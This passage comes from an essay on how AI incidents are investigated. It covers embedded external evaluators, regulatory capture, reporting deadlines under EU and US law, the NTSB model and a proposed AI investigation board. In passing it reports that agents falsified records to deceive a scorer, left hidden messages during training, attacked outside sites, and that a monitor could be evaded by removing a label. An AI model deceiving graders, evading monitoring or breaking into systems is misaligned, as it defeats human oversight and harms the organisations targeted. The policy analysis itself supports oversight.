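The plan also depends on arrangements that mostly don't exist. An evaluator can't have secure access by the end of the first day unless somebody has already signed the contract, and no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to make the second day's decisions. According to the proposal, the missing element is a trusted connection between the developer, the evaluator, officials and the institutions that review them, which they must set up beforehand. The 72 hours also start only when somebody notices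 the incident, and OpenAI noticed the July attack six days after it ended.

### Evaluators who are already inside

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose standing access inside a developer is agreed before any incident. METR tested the idea in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal agents. According to GovAI, the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and anyone could remove the label by changing a single setting. METR said the flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

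In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge. Both pledges go further than METR's 28 July proposal in one way, because an embedded team would have access before an incident, while METR had asked for access after one. But METR's proposal was specifically about incidents, and it isn't clear whether the arrangements the companies have since made focus on them.

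Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, says the access is for safety reviews. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four earlier incidents falls under a separate agreement, which suggests that the resident team's terms might not be enough for investigating the next incident. The team could still start quickly, since its members already have laptops and know whom to ask.

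OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal activity). Each works within an agreed scope, so the agreements would cover an incident only if it fell within one of the four scopes or OpenAI agreed to widen one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. That criticism is fair, and the difference between scoped and employee-level access matters most in an incident, when nobody knows in advance which systems will be relevant.

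Both companies could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to each contract. GovAI recommends that serious incidents trigger a targeted investigation within the continuing assessment, so the evaluator wouldn't need a new agreement.

Earlier access might have sped up the investigation of the July attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's own account supports this, since agents were leaving messages in the package store during training in May. An assessor who had heard about those messages would have known to ask for the whole board on the first day. It is much less certain that an assessor would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's on-call staff understood the 27 June alert and let the run continue, and an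 outsider without authority to stop it could only have objected.

### Familiarity and capture

The same closeness can make evaluators less willing to criticise. Regulators call this capture, meaning that the people who watch a company gradually come to share its interests. An embedded assessor eats lunch with the staff they assess, may hope to work for the company one day, and knows that a harsh report could end the arrangement.

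Older industries limit these pressures without giving up resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at each nuclear plant and rotates them. Certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. GovAI recommends similar rules for AI evaluators but concedes that rotation wastes the knowledge they have built up and that few people are qualified to replace those who leave. Where rotation isn't practical, GovAI suggests that colleagues based outside the developer periodically review the resident team's findings.

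Incidents create a conflict of interest that rotation doesn't solve. Suppose an embedded assessor reviews a developer's monitoring in October and calls it adequate, and in December an agent gets past it. The assessor then has to investigate its own mistake. It would be better for another evaluator to lead the investigation, with the resident team explaining the systems. OpenAI could arrange this easily with four assessors under contract. Anthropic would find it harder, because its other evaluators have less access than METR does.

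Familiarity with the developer is probably worth the risk in the first days of an investigation, when evaluators mainly need to find out which records exist and where they are. Judging the model's motives and the developer's conduct requires more distance from the developer, and by then there is time to bring in someone else.

### What the law requires

Legal deadlines can force a developer to report an incident, but they help outside evaluators only if someone shares the report with them or gives them access to the evidence.

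| Rule | Deadline | Access for an outside investigator |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Only for public authorities |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The same, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | None from the reporting duty |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
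| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | None |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026 | For an auditor the company hires |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems on the EU market, such as software that screens job applicants, so it would rarely cover a test in a laboratory. Under the article, until a provider has told the authorities about an incident, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Investigators of any AI incident would want such a rule. A similar rule for the largest developers could also require them to keep the model available for supervised questioning, which OpenAI did not do with HPIM.

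The code of practice is voluntary, but it's a better fit. A company that signs it sends a first report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The reports include a root cause analysis and go to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. This is the closest any of these rules come to an outside investigation with legal force. But the Act generally exempts models that a company uses only for research before release, so the Commission might have had clear authority to investigate GPT-5.6 Sol but doubtful authority to investigate HPIM.

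A lawyer could argue either way about whether California's law required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Sidhu and colleagues set out the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three parts of it require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody was hurt in the attack. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records to deceive a scorer, during a hacking test that wasn't designed to elicit deception. New York adopted the same definition, so the same uncertainty will apply to its shorter deadline, which takes effect in January 2027.

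In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. That requirement would plainly have covered the July attack, and it would be easier to apply because nobody would have to estimate catastrophic risk first.

The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before the standards exist. Auditors usually check whether a company's controls work rather than what an agent did in a particular incident. But an auditor who already had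 a contract and security clearance could begin an investigation quickly if the contract allowed it.

Illinois has gone further on audits. GovAI reports that the state's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. Developers must therefore give an outsider access, but they still choose the auditor, and an annual audit will seldom coincide with an incident.

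State attorneys general have other ways to demand evidence. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence after the July attack, and 42 attorneys general opened a wider investigation, The Next Web reports. They are looking for breaches of the law, which is a different task from explaining an agent's behaviour. Their demands also came after the disclosure, when OpenAI had already begun repairs.

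### How aviation investigates

Aviation investigators have separate deadlines for reporting facts and causes. Under Annex 13, the international rules on accident investigation, the country leading the investigation sends out a preliminary report within 30 days and tries to publish the final one within a year. If it misses that date, it issues a statement on each anniversary of the accident. The August report on OpenAI's agents came out 44 days after the attack ended, later than a preliminary crash report would be due, but it covered far more.

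A recent accident investigation shows how the two stages work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. A month later, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. It did not name the probable cause until June 2025, when it cited Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. Airlines could check their bolts after the first finding, but Boeing and its regulator needed the second to prevent other mistakes in the factory.

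The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, so it doesn't negotiate for evidence. It still needs the manufacturer's engineers, who understand the aircraft better than anyone else, so it makes the company a party to the investigation. A party supplies specialists who help collect the facts, and it can comment and propose findings. It can't send lawyers or insurers to represent it, and only the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the cause. When Boeing shared details of the panel investigation with journalists in 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the inquiry.

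OpenAI did much of what a good party to an NTSB investigation does. Its researchers explained the systems, repeated the tracing test and found errors in the drafts. But OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, held the evidence and could remove non-public information from the report, all powers the NTSB would have kept for itself.

### An investigation board for AI

The limits on the August investigation are an argument for a public board. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the company dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was somewhat longer, but virtually all the transcripts came from that week. According to The Next Web, outside researchers later said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites that the company had not disclosed. METR would have needed a new agreement to widen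 its inquiry in response, but a public board could have done so without one.

Congress can't easily fill the gap. Altman declined an invitation to the Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Liu, who cites the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley. METR's president, Painter, did appear, and submitted written testimony on the Hugging Face attack, patterns in agents' behaviour across the industry, and how to anticipate future incidents better. But a witness from METR can tell senators only what developers have agreed to let METR see and publish. A board with legal powers could obtain the facts without developers' consent and publish them for evaluators and legislators.

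Developers would object that a board might leak valuable secrets, and chains of thought do reveal how a company trains its models. Aviation law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, which pilots regard as private, but the NTSB publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could similarly read every chain of thought and publish the passages that support its findings. Unlike in August, the board would choose which passages to publish.

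Finding staff would be harder. The NTSB employs around 400 people, while the few evaluators who can do this work are already busy at Anthropic and OpenAI. A small board could keep the legal powers and appoint outside evaluators for each case, much as the European Commission can appoint experts. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a related scheme in a bipartisan House bill, under which auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce would examine the most powerful models. The board could use the same accreditation as a list of vetted investigators. Some of them would depend on developers for other work, so the board would have to check for conflicts of interest in each case.

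Companies may also say less if their answers could be used against them in a lawsuit. At the hearing, Hawley summed up the argument for liability as "if you break it, you pay for it", and victims do deserve compensation. US law partly separates accident investigations from litigation by barring the NTSB's reports and conclusions from lawsuits for damages. Plaintiffs can still gather their own evidence and use the factual records. An AI board would need the same protection, and it should cover employees who speak to investigators, since some now have reason to fear for their jobs.

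AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. An airline may fly the same type for 30 years, so finding the cause of an accident is still useful after 18 months. In that time, an AI developer will have replaced its model several times. This is a good reason not to copy aviation's final deadline, but a weak argument against having a board. The UK's AI Security Institute published the main facts of its incident in a week and its experiments on causes within three months, and an AI board could aim for similar dates. Some causes, such as impossible tasks and shared systems that agents can misuse, will also lead to trouble with the next model.

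Even with subpoena power, a board would have trouble learning that there was anything to investigate. A plane crash is obvious, but two of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic wrote to them. A board would therefore need a reporting duty that covers break-ins and near misses as well as deaths. The incident definition shared by California and New York is too narrow for that.
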